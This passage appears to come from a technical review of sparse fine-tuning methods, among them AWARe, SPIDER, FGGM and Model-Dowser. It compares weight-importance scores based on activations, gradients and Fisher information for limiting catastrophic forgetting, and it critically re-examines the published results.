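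### Scoring outputs instead of inputs

*AWARe* (Liao, Lv and colleagues, 2026; Juncheng Liao's group, not the one that developed PaFi) uses a layer's output activations rather than its inputs. It scores each output feature by how active it is and freezes weights a whole row at a time, where each row computes one feature. The score has no separate factor for weight size, although larger weights tend to produce larger outputs.

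For each calibration example i and output feature k, they take the norm of the feature's values over all the tokens, a_ik. They divide it by the combined norm of all the layer's output features on that example, then average over the B examples:

s_k = (1/B) · Σ_i [ a_ik / √(Σ_m a_im²) ]

The division stops a few long or unusually active examples from dominating the average. If two features have norms of 3 and 4 on one example and 30 and 40 on another, each example contributes scores of 0.6 and 0.8.

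It also cancels any rescaling of a whole matrix, but not the rescaling of single features. Doubling one row of the value matrix and halving the matching column of the output matrix raises that row's score, even though the model's behaviour is unchanged. A row-by-row Wanda mask doesn't have this weakness.

AWARe applies the score to the query, key and value matrices and to the projector, the component that passes image features to the language model. It ranks all their rows together and freezes the top 30%. The rest of the language model stays frozen, including the feed-forward matrices, which the researchers found too risky to train even with a mask. About 17.5% of the weights in each block remain trainable.

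They tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which they fine-tuned separately to answer questions about abstract diagrams (IconQA) and to write captions (COCO-Caption). Retention here is the percentage of its original accuracy that the model kept, averaged over four sets of questions about images. The comparison includes SPIDER (Huang and colleagues' method, which trains only the weights that matter more to the new task than to general ability) and LoRASculpt, which prunes LoRA's updates.

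| Method | Retention after IconQA | IconQA accuracy | Retention after captioning | Caption score (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 23.2 | 100 | 40.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.2 | 80.2 | 0.0 | 95.6 |
| LoRA | 73.3 | 63.7 | 81.6 | 110.3 |
| SPIDER | 90.0 | 85.3 | 89.2 | 114.7 |
| LoRASculpt | 91.8 | 85.3 | 88.8 | 120.4 |
| AWARe | 98.4 | 86.9 | 94.2 | 120.9 |

AWARe comes first in every column among the fine-tuned models, though LoRASculpt is very close on captioning. Full fine-tuning is a doubtful baseline because it destroyed nearly all of the model's old ability and produced worse captions than any other method. Liao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but a badly chosen learning rate could also have caused it. Their summary measure, "learning efficiency", divides each method's target score by full fine-tuning's, which is how AWARe reaches 108% on IconQA and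 127% on captioning.

The calibration examples in the main test came from the training sets of the same four datasets that measured retention, which could have given AWARe an advantage. The advantage seems small, since retention after fine-tuning on IconQA fell only from 98.4% to 97.4% when the calibration examples were instead 600 questions from MMMU, a general benchmark of college-level problems with images.

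The result also doesn't depend much on freezing exactly 30% of the rows. Freezing only the top 1% gave 95.6% retention after IconQA, while freezing a random 30% protected the old tasks far less, so a small number of very active rows may account for most of the benefit. Freezing 90% raised retention to 99.8% but cut IconQA accuracy to 54.6.

On a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, full fine-tuning learned normally and AWARe no longer beat it on the new task. Accuracy on medical questions rose from 35.7% to 52.1% with full fine-tuning and to 47.7% with AWARe, so AWARe achieved about 73% of full fine-tuning's gain. The proportion was almost the same on a driving task. AWARe still retained far more of the model's earlier abilities. After the medical training, accuracy on questions about science diagrams fell from 74% to 73% with AWARe and to 4% with full fine-tuning.

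AWARe prevented forgetting less well when the same group trained LLaVA on five subjects in turn: satellite images, medicine, driving, science and finance. They recomputed the mask before each new subject, using 100 saved examples from every earlier one. AWARe had the highest average accuracy at the end, 62.1 against 60.3 for the next best method, DISCO, because the model learned each subject better initially. But accuracy on earlier subjects dropped by an average of 6.7 points after the model learned them, compared with 5.6 for DISCO. With AWARe, medical accuracy fell from 59.4 to 47.0.

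### Using the score to choose what to train

Ilin's group use the Wanda score for a different purpose. Their method, Super, picks a very small set of weights to train so that a model can learn a new task efficiently. A second method, Supra, divides the same budget between a sparse mask and LoRA. If the budget is large enough for LoRA matrices of rank 8 (eight columns in one and eight rows in the other), a Supra setting of 0.8 gives LoRA rank 6 and uses the rest for individual weights.

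They trained two language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B, on Math17K, a set of arithmetic problems, and tested them on six other sets. Llama-3-8B had about 21 million trainable weights, 0.26% of its total. For each method, they chose the learning rate using held-out training problems, tried both one and three passes through the data, and reported whichever run scored higher on the tests.

The headline figures for the larger model seem to count against activations. Training the smallest weights gave an average accuracy of 79.02, and training those with the lowest Wanda scores gave 72.73. However, the first figure comes from a single pass through the data and the second from three. With the number of passes held equal, the order depends on which schedule one looks at:

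| Weights trained in Llama-3-8B | One pass | Three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 79.02 | 42.96 |
| Lowest Wanda score | 22.29 | 72.73 |
| Largest | 57.41 | 59.36 |
| Highest Wanda score | 34.41 | 26.10 |
| Random | 33.74 | 45.80 |

The smaller model shows the same reversal. Training its smallest weights gave 59.31 after one pass and 43.60 after three, while training the weights with the lowest Wanda scores gave 37.00 and 55.46.

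Differences this large probably have little to do with which weights were trained. Every figure comes from a single run, and two of the runs happen to show how much results can vary. Super and SIFT, another method in the comparison, each have a version that trains a random selection of the same number of weights. After one pass at the same learning rate, SIFT's version scored 77.83 and Super's scored 33.74.

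After one pass, the model in which the weights with the lowest Wanda scores were trained solved 98.17% of the problems in the MultiArith test set but only 1.27% in AddSub, although both consist of short word problems. Its perplexity on the reference answers was 1.13, the same as that of the model that scored 79.02. Some runs probably failed because they learned to phrase their answers in a way that the marking program couldn't read.

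The choice of weights hardly mattered in a more stable set of runs on a smaller dataset, Math7K. The 8-billion-weight model reached 71.77 when choosing the weights with the lowest Wanda scores, 71.32 with the highest and 72.13 with a random selection. LoRA reached 72.39. Supra's best results on Math17K, 79.12 for the larger model and 62.23 for the smaller, were the highest of any method with that budget, but they beat the next-best results by only 0.1 and 1.16 points, far less than the apparent variation between runs.

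Even a clear win for magnitude in these tests would not contradict SSU's results, because the same property can make a mask good for learning and bad for retention. Suppose two weights are both 0.01, but one has an input with norm 50 and the other an input with norm 1. A magnitude mask scores them equally and trains both. Their Wanda scores are 0.5 and 0.01, so a Wanda mask would train the second weight before the first. If training moves each weight by 0.001, the layer's output changes by 0.05 for the first weight and 0.001 for the second. Changing the first weight therefore affects the output 50 times as much, which helps the model learn quickly but also disturbs the old computation more.

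This conflict is greatest when the new task relies on the same active inputs as the old tasks. If the target data strongly activates features that were weakly active on the calibration data, a Wanda mask leaves the weights that the new task needs most trainable, and the model can learn without much damage to its old abilities. This may be partly true of adapting an English model to Igbo, which would help to explain how SSU performed about as well as full fine-tuning with half of the columns frozen.

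Ilin's group didn't measure how much of the models' other abilities each mask preserved. Their appendix adds results for more schedules and datasets, but all the accuracy figures are for arithmetic problems, and the perplexity figures are for the answers to those problems.

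## What do gradients measure, and on which data should they be taken?

The Wanda score estimates a weight's effect on the output of a single layer. A gradient measures a weight's effect on the loss, so it also reflects how every later layer transforms the change. The loss depends on the data used to compute it, and gradients taken on source data and on target data lead to very different masks.

### What a small change does to the source loss

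Let L be the model's average loss on source data. If fine-tuning moves each weight i by a small amount δ_i from its pretrained value, L changes by about

Σ_i g_i δ_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij δ_i δ_j

Here g_i is the gradient for weight i, averaged over the data. H_ij is a second derivative (curvature), which measures how quickly the gradient for weight i changes as weight j changes.

At a minimum of the loss, every average gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step would lower the loss. Pretraining doesn't reach an exact minimum, but it pushes the average gradient on its own data towards zero, so the first sum contributes little. Two weights with zero gradient can still differ greatly in how much changing them raises the loss. If their curvatures are 100 and 1, moving each by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 and 0.005 respectively.

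An average source gradient measured on a small sample is also mostly noise. If the gradients of single examples cancel out over the whole dataset, their average over 1,000 examples will still be around 3% of the typical size of a single example's gradient, in a direction that depends on which examples were sampled.

The matrix of second derivatives has one entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to store for a large model. The usual remedy is to keep only the diagonal entries H_ii, which gives an estimated damage of ½ Σ H_ii δ_i². Like the Wanda score, this estimate ignores interactions between weights. Deleting a weight means setting δ_i to −w_i, which gives ½ H_ii w_i², the score used in Optimal Brain Damage. In fine-tuning, the estimate depends on the curvature and how far the weight moves, not on the weight's own size.

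### Fisher information, true and empirical

Fisher information usually stands in for the curvature. For weight i it is

F_i = average over inputs x of E_y [ (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w_i)² ]

where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y, and E_y averages over answers drawn from those same probabilities. Squaring before averaging is essential. If a weight's gradient is 3 on one example and −3 on another, the average is 0 but the average square is 9. Both predictions depend strongly on the weight, even though the two examples pull it in opposite directions.

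Sung and colleagues justify the score as a measure of how much the model's output probabilities change. The standard measure of that change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about ½ Σ F_i δ_i² for small weight changes if we again ignore interactions. They omit the ½, which doesn't affect the ranking. Fisher information therefore measures how much a model's predictions change, whether or not they improve.

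The Fisher matrix is also closely related to curvature. For the usual training losses, it equals the part of the loss's second derivatives that remains if the network's outputs are treated as linear in its weights (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*). The other part vanishes when the model fits the data perfectly.

Many researchers use the empirical Fisher, which uses the dataset's correct answers instead of answers drawn from the model. This saves computation but can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and raising a weight by one unit raises the log-odds of "yes" by one. The gradient is 0.1 for "yes" and −0.9 for "no", so the empirical Fisher is 0.01 if the recorded answer is "yes" and 0.81 if it is "no". The true Fisher averages these two squares, weighted by the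 model's probabilities, which gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

If "yes" is correct on 90% of such examples, the empirical Fisher is also 0.09. It is 0.01 if "yes" is always correct and 0.41 if "yes" is correct half the time. The model's sensitivity to the weight is the same in all three cases. On a new task, where a model is often confident and wrong, the empirical Fisher therefore mixes sensitivity with error.

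Kunstner and colleagues argue that the conditions under which the two versions agree are unlikely to hold in practice, and that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature. They are mainly concerned with optimisation, where the matrix sets the direction and size of each step. Choosing a mask is less demanding because it needs only a rough ranking of the weights. Sung and colleagues got the same average GLUE score, 82.5, with both versions.

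But that test may have been an easy one. It used scores computed before training, through a new classification layer with random weights. Such a layer probably gives each answer in a two-way task a probability near 50%. At exactly 50%, the gradients for the two answers are equal and opposite, so their squares are the same and the two versions of the Fisher agree whatever the correct answer is.

### A penalty or a freeze

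Kirkpatrick's elastic weight consolidation follows directly from this expansion. If we drop the average gradient, use Fisher information for the curvature and ignore interactions between weights, the estimated increase in the old task's loss is ½ Σ F_i δ_i². The method multiplies this by λ and adds it to the new task's loss as a penalty. According to *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), the original work used the true Fisher, computed at the weights reached after training on the old task.

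The penalty lets an important weight move if the target loss has a large enough gradient on it. Suppose that gradient is a constant 0.01 for each of two weights, λ is 1, and the weights' Fisher values are 10 and 0.1. The weights stop moving when the penalty's gradient cancels the target gradient, at distances of 0.001 and 0.1 from their old values. A mask that froze the first weight would keep it exactly at its old value and let the second move for as long as the target gradient lasted.

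The quality of the Fisher estimate may matter less than having some estimate for each weight. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaces the Fisher in elastic weight consolidation with the running average of squared gradients that optimisers such as Adam already keep. On image tasks learned in sequence, this worked slightly better than the Fisher itself, and both worked much better than an equal penalty on every weight. But many published results may understate how well elastic weight consolidation works. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that researchers rarely describe how they compute the Fisher, and that the most common way is even cruder than the empirical version.

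### Protecting the source, learning the target

So far the gradients have come from source data, where a high Fisher value marks a weight to protect. On target data, the average gradient is usually not close to zero, because the model has not yet learned the task. A large target gradient marks a weight whose adjustment would quickly reduce the new loss, but it does not measure what else the weight does.

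Three scores based on gradients are common, and they measure different things:

- |g| is how fast the loss changes as the weight moves.
- |gW|, the gradient times the weight, estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were deleted. It comes from pruning, where it is known as SNIP.
- g², averaged over examples, is the empirical Fisher.

Squaring doesn't change a ranking by size, so |g| and g² pick the same weights unless the gradients are squared before they are averaged. Under the rescaling described earlier, multiplying a weight by c leaves |gW| the same but divides |g| by c and g² by c².

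Learning the target with little damage to the source requires information from both datasets. If weight i has target gradient g_i and source Fisher F_i, moving it by δ_i gives an approximate change in target loss plus λ times the source damage of g_i δ_i + (λ/2) F_i δ_i². The movement δ_i = −g_i / (λF_i) minimises this sum, lowering it by g_i² / (2λF_i). If only some of the weights can be trained, the best ones are therefore those with the highest ratio of squared target gradient to source Fisher.

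A weight with a target gradient of 2 and a source Fisher of 4 has a ratio of squared gradient to Fisher of 1. A weight with a gradient of 1 and a Fisher of 0.1 has a ratio of 10. A mask based only on target gradients would select the first weight before the second, even though training the second gives ten times as much net gain. This comparison assumes small steps and no interactions between weights, but it shows why such a mask would protect old abilities only by chance.

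Two experiments support this. In the captioning test described earlier, Huang and colleagues' model kept no more of its old ability when they trained only the half of the weights with the largest target gradients than it did under full fine-tuning, while training a random half preserved more. In Yamaguchi's comparison, models trained with GMT, the target-gradient method, also lost far more chat ability than those trained with the source-based mask.

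### Masks built for learning

Most work on target gradients was not meant to prevent forgetting. Sung and colleagues designed their Fisher mask, FISH Mask, to save storage and communication. It averaged 82.6 on the GLUE test set, matching full fine-tuning, while a random mask of the same size averaged 76.8. Computing the scores on 32 examples was enough for the best results.

Gradient-based Parameter Selection (GPS), from Zhang and colleagues, trains, for each neuron, the incoming weights with the largest gradients. To avoid sending gradients through an untrained classification layer, they score the weights using a different loss, which is lower when images of the same class have similar internal features. They compared several alternatives on five sets of closely related categories, such as bird species and car models. The averages below are calculated from their scores for each set.

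| Weights trained | Ranked or drawn within | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | each neuron | 91.4 |
| Largest gradients | each layer | 91.1 |
| Largest gradients | whole network | 90.8 |
| Random | each neuron | 90.8 |
| Random | whole network | 90.5 |
| Largest weights | each neuron | 90.7 |
| Largest gradients, through an untrained classifier | each neuron | 90.7 |

Every mask here beat full fine-tuning, which reached 88.5. Once the trained weights were spread evenly over the neurons, choosing them by gradient added only about half a point over choosing them at random, and that advantage disappeared when the gradients were computed through an untrained classifier. Sung's group found such gradients good enough, but they compared against weights chosen at random from the whole network, which is an easier baseline to beat.

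### Eight scores on the same tasks

In *Refining Salience-Aware Sparse Fine-Tuning Strategies for Language Models*, Liu, Thomas and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest comparison of scores for learning a target task. Besides |gW|, Fisher information, the gradient and weight magnitude, they tested two variants of |gW| (one squared, one keeping the sign), SynFlow (which needs no data) and GRaSP (which uses second derivatives). They always trained the highest-scoring weights, so their magnitude mask trains the largest weights, whereas PaFi and NanoAdam train the smallest.

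They trained five small language models on GLUE tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also trained Gemma2-2B on mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. With each mask, they trained as many weights as in the LoRA baseline, between 0.18% and 0.97% of the model.

| Score | OPT-125M | OPT-350M | OPT-1.3B | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | GSM8K |
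|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 86.9 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 87.4 | 90.3 | 43.7 |
| Gradient × weight (SNIP) | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 89.0 | 34.7 |
| Fisher information | 82.9 | 78.3 | 85.1 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 35.9 |
| GRaSP | 86.1 | 85.5 | 88.6 | 83.8 | 86.8 | 43.6 |
| Magnitude | 77.9 | 77.0 | 86.8 | 74.3 | 65.7 | 32.3 |
| LoRA, for comparison | 86.8 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 34.0 |

(For Fisher information on OPT-125M, Liu's group print an average of 72.3, but their six task scores average 82.9.)

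The plain gradient came first in every column, but it led LoRA by less than one point on GLUE. The paper concludes that second-order scores bring no real benefit. It counts Fisher information as second-order, but the formula it uses needs only first derivatives, so GRaSP is the real test of that claim. GRaSP nearly matched the gradient on GSM8K and did worse on GLUE.

Fisher information did badly partly because of a few failed runs. With OPT-350M it scored 35.5 on MNLI, where guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33. With BERT-base it beat the plain gradient on three of the six tasks. It is odd that Fisher information and the plain gradient gave different results, since squaring alone can't change how weights rank by gradient magnitude. The squared and unsquared versions of |gW| gave almost identical results, as expected. Liu's group may have averaged the squares for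 Fisher information but not for the plain gradient. They also define the gradient score without taking its absolute value, and a mask that followed this definition literally would train only weights with large positive gradients.

On GSM8K, the gradient mask beat LoRA by 9.7 points. The paper's introduction gives this lead as 22.6%, but 22.6 points is the mask's gain over the original model, which scored 21.1. The comparison with LoRA also needs care because LoRA was trained at a learning rate of 0.00002, and in Ilin's arithmetic experiments it needed a much higher one.

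Static masks did as well as dynamic ones in most of these tests. When Liu's group recomputed the gradient mask every 1,000 steps, the average score fell from 86.9 to 84.9 for OPT-125M and from 88.5 to 86.1 for OPT-350M, but it rose from 87.4 to 88.3 for BERT-base. They reset the optimiser's running averages each time the mask changed, which may have lowered the dynamic masks' scores.

The result probably depends on starting from a pretrained model. Sung and colleagues also trained an image classifier from scratch, updating 0.5% of the weights at a time. It reached 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a fixed Fisher mask and 90.5% with a mask recomputed after every pass through the data.

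Liu and colleagues did not measure forgetting. Their closest test was to train Gemma2-2B and Qwen2-7B on general conversations and then test them on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The gradient mask averaged 61.9, magnitude 61.7, LoRA 61.5 and Fisher information 60.2. But they didn't report the models' scores before training, so we can't tell whether any of the masks preserved the models' knowledge. They also didn't test a random mask.

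Kang, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, did test one, and the plain gradient lost to it. They trained 0.1% of the weights of three language models on seven tasks:

| Weights trained | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67.2 | 77.0 | 85.3 |
| Random 0.1% | 66.3 | 75.0 | 84.2 |
| Largest gradients, 0.1% | 64.4 | 71.4 | 83.4 |
| GEM, 0.1% | 68.9 | 77.5 | 85.5 |

Kang's group gave each layer the same number of trainable weights in the gradient mask, while Liu's group ranked all layers together. That probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because in Liu's tests with OPT-125M and OPT-350M, ranking within each layer instead changed the average by only 0.3 points. The learning rates and tasks also differed. The evidence so far suggests that the plain gradient is a reasonable way to choose which weights to train, but not reliably better than choosing them at random.

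### Combining gradients with weight size

GEM ranks weights by |g/W|, the absolute value of the gradient divided by the weight. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 20, so it ranks above a weight of 1 with a gradient of 0.5, which scores 0.5. Kang and colleagues argue that changing a weight affects the model more when the change is large relative to the weight.

Their theory doesn't establish this. A small gradient descent step on weight i lowers the loss by about η · g_i², where η is the learning rate and g_i is the weight's gradient, regardless of the weight's size. The ratio is also more sensitive to rescaling than the gradient is, although they call it scale-invariant. Doubling a weight and halving its partner leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it halves the doubled weight's gradient and cuts its ratio to a quarter.

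GEM also sets how many weights to train in each layer. It multiplies the overall size of a layer's ratios by their entropy, which is high when the ratios are spread evenly over many weights. Layers with large, evenly spread ratios therefore get more trainable weights.

This allocation seems to account for GEM's advantage over random selection. When Kang's group ranked weights by the ratio but gave every layer an equal share, OPT-1.3B scored 68.3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It scored 69.8 with a random mask and 72.7 with the full method. The equal-share version scored below the random mask in all eight reported combinations of model and task. Like Liu's group, Kang's group measured only performance on the target.

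SPIDER uses the same two ingredients, but Huang and colleagues designed it to prevent forgetting. They treat a weight's size as a sign of its importance to the source and its gradient as a sign of its importance to the target. To compare the two, they put both on a common scale:

I = σ( (|w*| − mean) / standard deviation )

G = σ( (|g| − mean) / standard deviation )

Here w* is the pretrained weight, g is the target gradient accumulated over training, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. SPIDER trains a weight only if G > I. A weight one standard deviation smaller than average, with a gradient half a standard deviation above average, has I = 0.27 and G = 0.62, so SPIDER trains it.

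The calculation uses no source data. In the ratio derived above, SPIDER uses the weight's magnitude in place of its source Fisher, so it has the weaknesses of magnitude as a measure of importance.

The selected weights don't all move freely either. SPIDER gives each one a value M = G / (G + I), divides it by the average M of the selected weights and caps the result at 1. After each training step it applies

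w ← M · w + (1 − M) · w*

With M = 1, the weight keeps its new value. With M = 0.9, it moves a tenth of the way back to its pretrained value, so even if every step had the same size and direction, it would never get more than nine steps away. If a weight stops meeting the condition G > I, M becomes 0 and the weight returns at once to its pretrained value. SPIDER therefore lies between a mask and an elastic penalty.

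Huang's group trained VILA1.5-3B on four target tasks, updating the last two layers of its language component and the connector that feeds it image features. Before training, the model averaged 61.4 on four source benchmarks.

| Target task | Retention: full | Retention: random half | Retention: SPIDER | Target: full | Target: random half | Target: SPIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k (captions) | 47.0 | 51.7 | 55.4 | 66.7 | 70.2 | 83.5 |
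| COCO-Caption | 48.2 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 102.1 | 106.2 | 122.7 |
| IconQA (diagrams) | 41.4 | 50.1 | 55.3 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 84.1 |
| ScienceQA | 52.2 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 76.0 |

SPIDER kept the most source ability on all four tasks. It also produced much better captions, but learned slightly less than the random half on the two question-answering tasks. Full fine-tuning is again a weak baseline for captions, since it left the model's COCO-Caption score below the 107.6 it had before training.

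On Flickr30k, limiting how far the trained weights could move improved both retention and the caption score more than the rule for choosing them did. Training the half of the weights with the smallest magnitudes gave retention of 52.5 and a caption score of 70.3. Training the weights with G > I instead, and letting them move freely, gave 52.7 and 73.4, so adding gradients to magnitude helped the model learn but made almost no difference to what it kept. Limiting the weights' movement with partial updates then raised retention to 55.4 and the caption score to 83.5.

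### Fisher information from the new task

*FGGM* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes the empirical Fisher on the new task, which is attractive because it requires no old data. The method adds up the Fisher over each row of a weight matrix. By default, it trains the 30% of rows with the highest totals and freezes the rest. (The printed formula would train 70%, but the paper's explanation and results both fit 30%.) The paper describes the method as preserving critical parameters, which suggests a Fisher score computed on old tasks, so it is important to check which data a score comes from.

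They tested it by training Qwen2-1.5B on the eight tasks of TRACE, one after another. The tasks include classifying political stances, summarising meetings, completing code and simplifying German text. The general score below averages six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, reading and arithmetic, and the TRACE score averages performance on the tasks learned so far.

| Method | General | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
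| Original model | 52.5 | 31.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.9 | 49.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| Replaying old examples | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| LoRA | 49.5 | 43.0 |
| MIGU, 30% trained | 55.2 | 44.1 |
| FGGM, 30% trained | 55.8 | 46.0 |
| FGGM, 50% trained | 53.8 | 49.6 |
| FGGM, 10% trained | 57.7 | 40.1 |

Elastic weight consolidation could use data from earlier TRACE tasks but not the data behind the general benchmarks. It did slightly better than full fine-tuning on TRACE and no better on general ability. A score computed on source data can protect only the abilities that data represents, and data from a few recent tasks is a poor sample of what a language model learned in pretraining.

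With 30% of rows trained, FGGM had a higher general score than full fine-tuning but learned less. With 50% trained, it beat full fine-tuning on both measures. Much of the benefit may come from training fewer weights, whichever they are, so these results may not contradict the finding that target gradients don't protect old abilities. Tan and colleagues didn't test a random mask, which would have helped check this. MIGU, which trains the rows with the largest output activations, had nearly the same general score as FGGM with the same share trained. AWARe does the opposite and freezes the most active rows, but it also reduced forgetting, and both methods beat full fine-tuning.

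The general score isn't a pure measure of retention either. It rose above the original model's 52.5 and kept rising as FGGM trained fewer rows, reaching 57.7 when 10% of rows were trained. Since freezing can't add ability by itself, some of the TRACE training must have helped on the general benchmarks, perhaps by teaching arithmetic or the expected form of an answer.

Choosing whole rows helped somewhat. The general score was 54.9 and the TRACE score 45.7 with single entries, compared with 53.2 and 43.2 with whole columns. FGGM also beat MIGU by about two points on each measure with Qwen2-7B, but Tan's group reports no result for full fine-tuning at that size.

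## How is a weight's effect on the model's output estimated?

The empirical Fisher needs recorded answers. Other scores estimate how much the model's output would change if a weight changed, whether or not the answer got worse. They don't use the loss, so a developer can compute them on any input, including text the model wrote itself.

### Sensitivity without a loss

Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, proposed this approach for networks that learn tasks one after another. Let f be the network's output, a list of numbers such as one score for each possible class. If a weight w changes by a small amount δ, the output moves by about |δ| · ‖∂f/∂w‖. They assume the same small δ for every weight, so it drops out of the ranking, and they average the rest over N inputs:

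Ω = (1/N) · Σ_n ‖∂f(x_n)/∂w‖

The formula for the importance score Ω doesn't include the weight's own size. Training on the next task then penalizes changes to each weight in the same way as elastic weight consolidation, but with Ω in place of the Fisher information.

Gradients of the model's output may be more useful than gradients of the loss, which are close to zero once a network fits its training data. Training doesn't minimize the output itself, so its gradients still show how much each weight affects it.

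Computing ‖∂f/∂w‖ exactly takes one backward pass for every number in the output. Aljundi's group instead use the gradient of ‖f‖², the squared length of the output, which takes a single pass. In their test, accuracy on the first task fell by 0.50 points with this shortcut and 0.51 with the full calculation. The shortcut measures only changes in length, so it can miss changes in direction. For example, if the output is (3, 4) and changing a weight moves it in the direction (4, −3), the output turns without getting longer, and the weight scores zero on that input.

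They tested the method on AlexNet, an early image classifier, with four pairs of tasks, such as flowers followed by birds. Averaged over the pairs, accuracy on the first task fell by 9.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.2 with elastic weight consolidation and 0.8 with their method. Accuracy on the second task averaged 55.4%, 53.4% and 53.1%, in the same order. Measuring a weight's effect on the output therefore worked about as well as measuring its effect on the loss, and it didn't require labels.

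A version that needs less computation treats each layer separately and scores a weight by multiplying the activations at its two ends. It led to more forgetting, about 3 points on average compared with 1 for the full version, which suggests that how later layers process a change matters.

A weight's score also depends on the inputs used to compute it. Aljundi and colleagues computed the scores only on images of a single species of flower, then trained the network on seven more tasks. Its accuracy fell by 2% on that species and by 8% on the whole flower dataset. Accuracy on the last task was 84%, compared with 69% when they computed the scores on all the flowers.

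Output sensitivity is closely related to the true Fisher. If a model predicts numbers with normally distributed errors of variance 1, the Fisher information of a weight is the average of ‖∂f/∂w‖². The two can differ for a language model, whose outputs are usually logits, one score for each possible next token. If changing a weight only adds the same amount to every logit, its output sensitivity is above zero but its Fisher information is zero, because the predicted probabilities stay the same.

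### From one weight to the output

Model-Dowser applies the same idea to large models. In a layer Y = WX, changing weight W_ij by Δ changes output feature y_i by Δ · x_j.

The next step is to find what the rest of the network does with that change. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to the layer's output features. Its column i, written J_i, holds the rate at which each number in f changes as y_i changes. For a small Δ,

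Δf ≈ J_i · Δ · x_j

and, taking lengths,

‖Δf‖ ≈ ‖J_i‖ · |Δ| · |x_j|

If ‖J_i‖ is 4 and the input is 3, changing the weight by 0.01 moves the output by about 0.12.

The approximation treats the later layers as linear, so it holds only near the weights at which it was computed. As training changes the model, its sensitivities and activations also change. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) argues that a fixed mask therefore goes out of date, and proposes measuring the drift by counting the entries that differ between the ideal masks at two training steps.

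For many weights changing at once, Hwang and colleagues add up the separate effects:

‖Δf‖ ≲ Σ ‖J_i‖ · |ΔW_ij| · |x_j|

where the sum runs over every weight in every layer. This is an upper bound because separate changes can cancel out. It is usually a loose one. If 10,000 weights each moved the output by 0.001 in unrelated directions, the total movement would be about 0.1, while the bound would be 10.

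None of this can rank weights before training, because nobody yet knows how far each one will move. Hwang's group replace the unknown change with the weight's current size, which gives the Jacobian score:

S_ij = ‖J_i‖ · |W_ij| · |x_j|

This is the Wanda score for a single input, multiplied by the sensitivity of the final output. They average it over their prompts, rank the weights within each layer and train the lowest-scoring ones. (The bound covers all layers together, so minimising it for a fixed number of trained weights would call for one list.)

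With this substitution, the score estimates how much the output would move if the weight were pruned, because deleting a weight changes it by its own size. Hwang and colleagues call the score a "conservative first-order surrogate" and say it doesn't aim to predict the actual shift. They also say the sum of the scores bounds the total shift, but this is true only if no weight moves further than its own size.

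Small weights can break that condition, as the NanoAdam example showed. If every Adam step were full-length and in the same direction, a weight would move by about 0.008 over the roughly 390 steps of the main experiments, at a learning rate of 0.00002. Most weights would move much less because real steps partly cancel. But if the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 31% of them are smaller than 0.008 in magnitude, and the score is most likely to leave these weights trainable.

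### Random signs and generated prompts

Calculating every column of the Jacobian directly would take one backward pass for each number in the output. Hwang's group use the Hutchinson estimator, which needs only a few passes. It multiplies each number in the output by a random sign, +1 or −1, and adds up the results. One backward pass gives the derivative of this sum with respect to every feature in every layer. For feature i, this derivative is ξ · J_i, where ξ is the list of signs and J_i is the feature's column of the Jacobian. The average of its square over random choices of ξ is ‖J_i‖².

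Suppose J_i = (3, 4), which has length 5. Adding its entries under the four possible combinations of signs gives 7, −1, 1 and −7. The squares of these sums average 25, the squared length of J_i, because the products of different entries are positive as often as they are negative and cancel in the average. Unlike the shortcut in Memory Aware Synapses, random signs capture changes in the output in every direction.

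In practice, Hwang's group average absolute values instead of squares, because squaring a small number can round it to zero in low-precision arithmetic. In the 16-bit format FP16, for example, the square of 0.0001 is too small to store. They prove that the average absolute value is between 71% and 100% of the true length. They conclude that using it preserves the ranking, but a range that wide allows some columns to change order. For example, the columns (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, but their average absolute values are 4 and 5.

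The inputs are the 64 model-generated prompts mentioned earlier, which the researchers use because pretraining data is often unavailable. They use 8 lists of random signs for each prompt.

To check these prompts, they compared the resulting scores with scores from 64 real text questions taken from the source tasks. The rank correlation was 0.891. They also marked the top 10% of weights under each set of scores. The two masks disagreed on 5% of all weights, so they shared about three quarters of the marked ones.

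These figures are less reassuring than they look because both sets of scores include the same weight sizes, so they would agree to some extent even if the sensitivities and activations were unrelated. If the weights follow a bell curve and the sensitivities and activations together typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, the shared weight sizes alone would produce a correlation of roughly 0.8. The mask comparison also uses the top 10% of scores, whereas the main experiments train the bottom 10%, so it does not test the cutoff used in those experiments.

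The models also accept images, but the prompts contain only text. Scores computed with synthetic images added had a rank correlation of 0.882 with the text-only scores. The images were random noise with the average colours of a photograph collection, so this is weak evidence of how real pictures would affect the scores.

### How well Model-Dowser works

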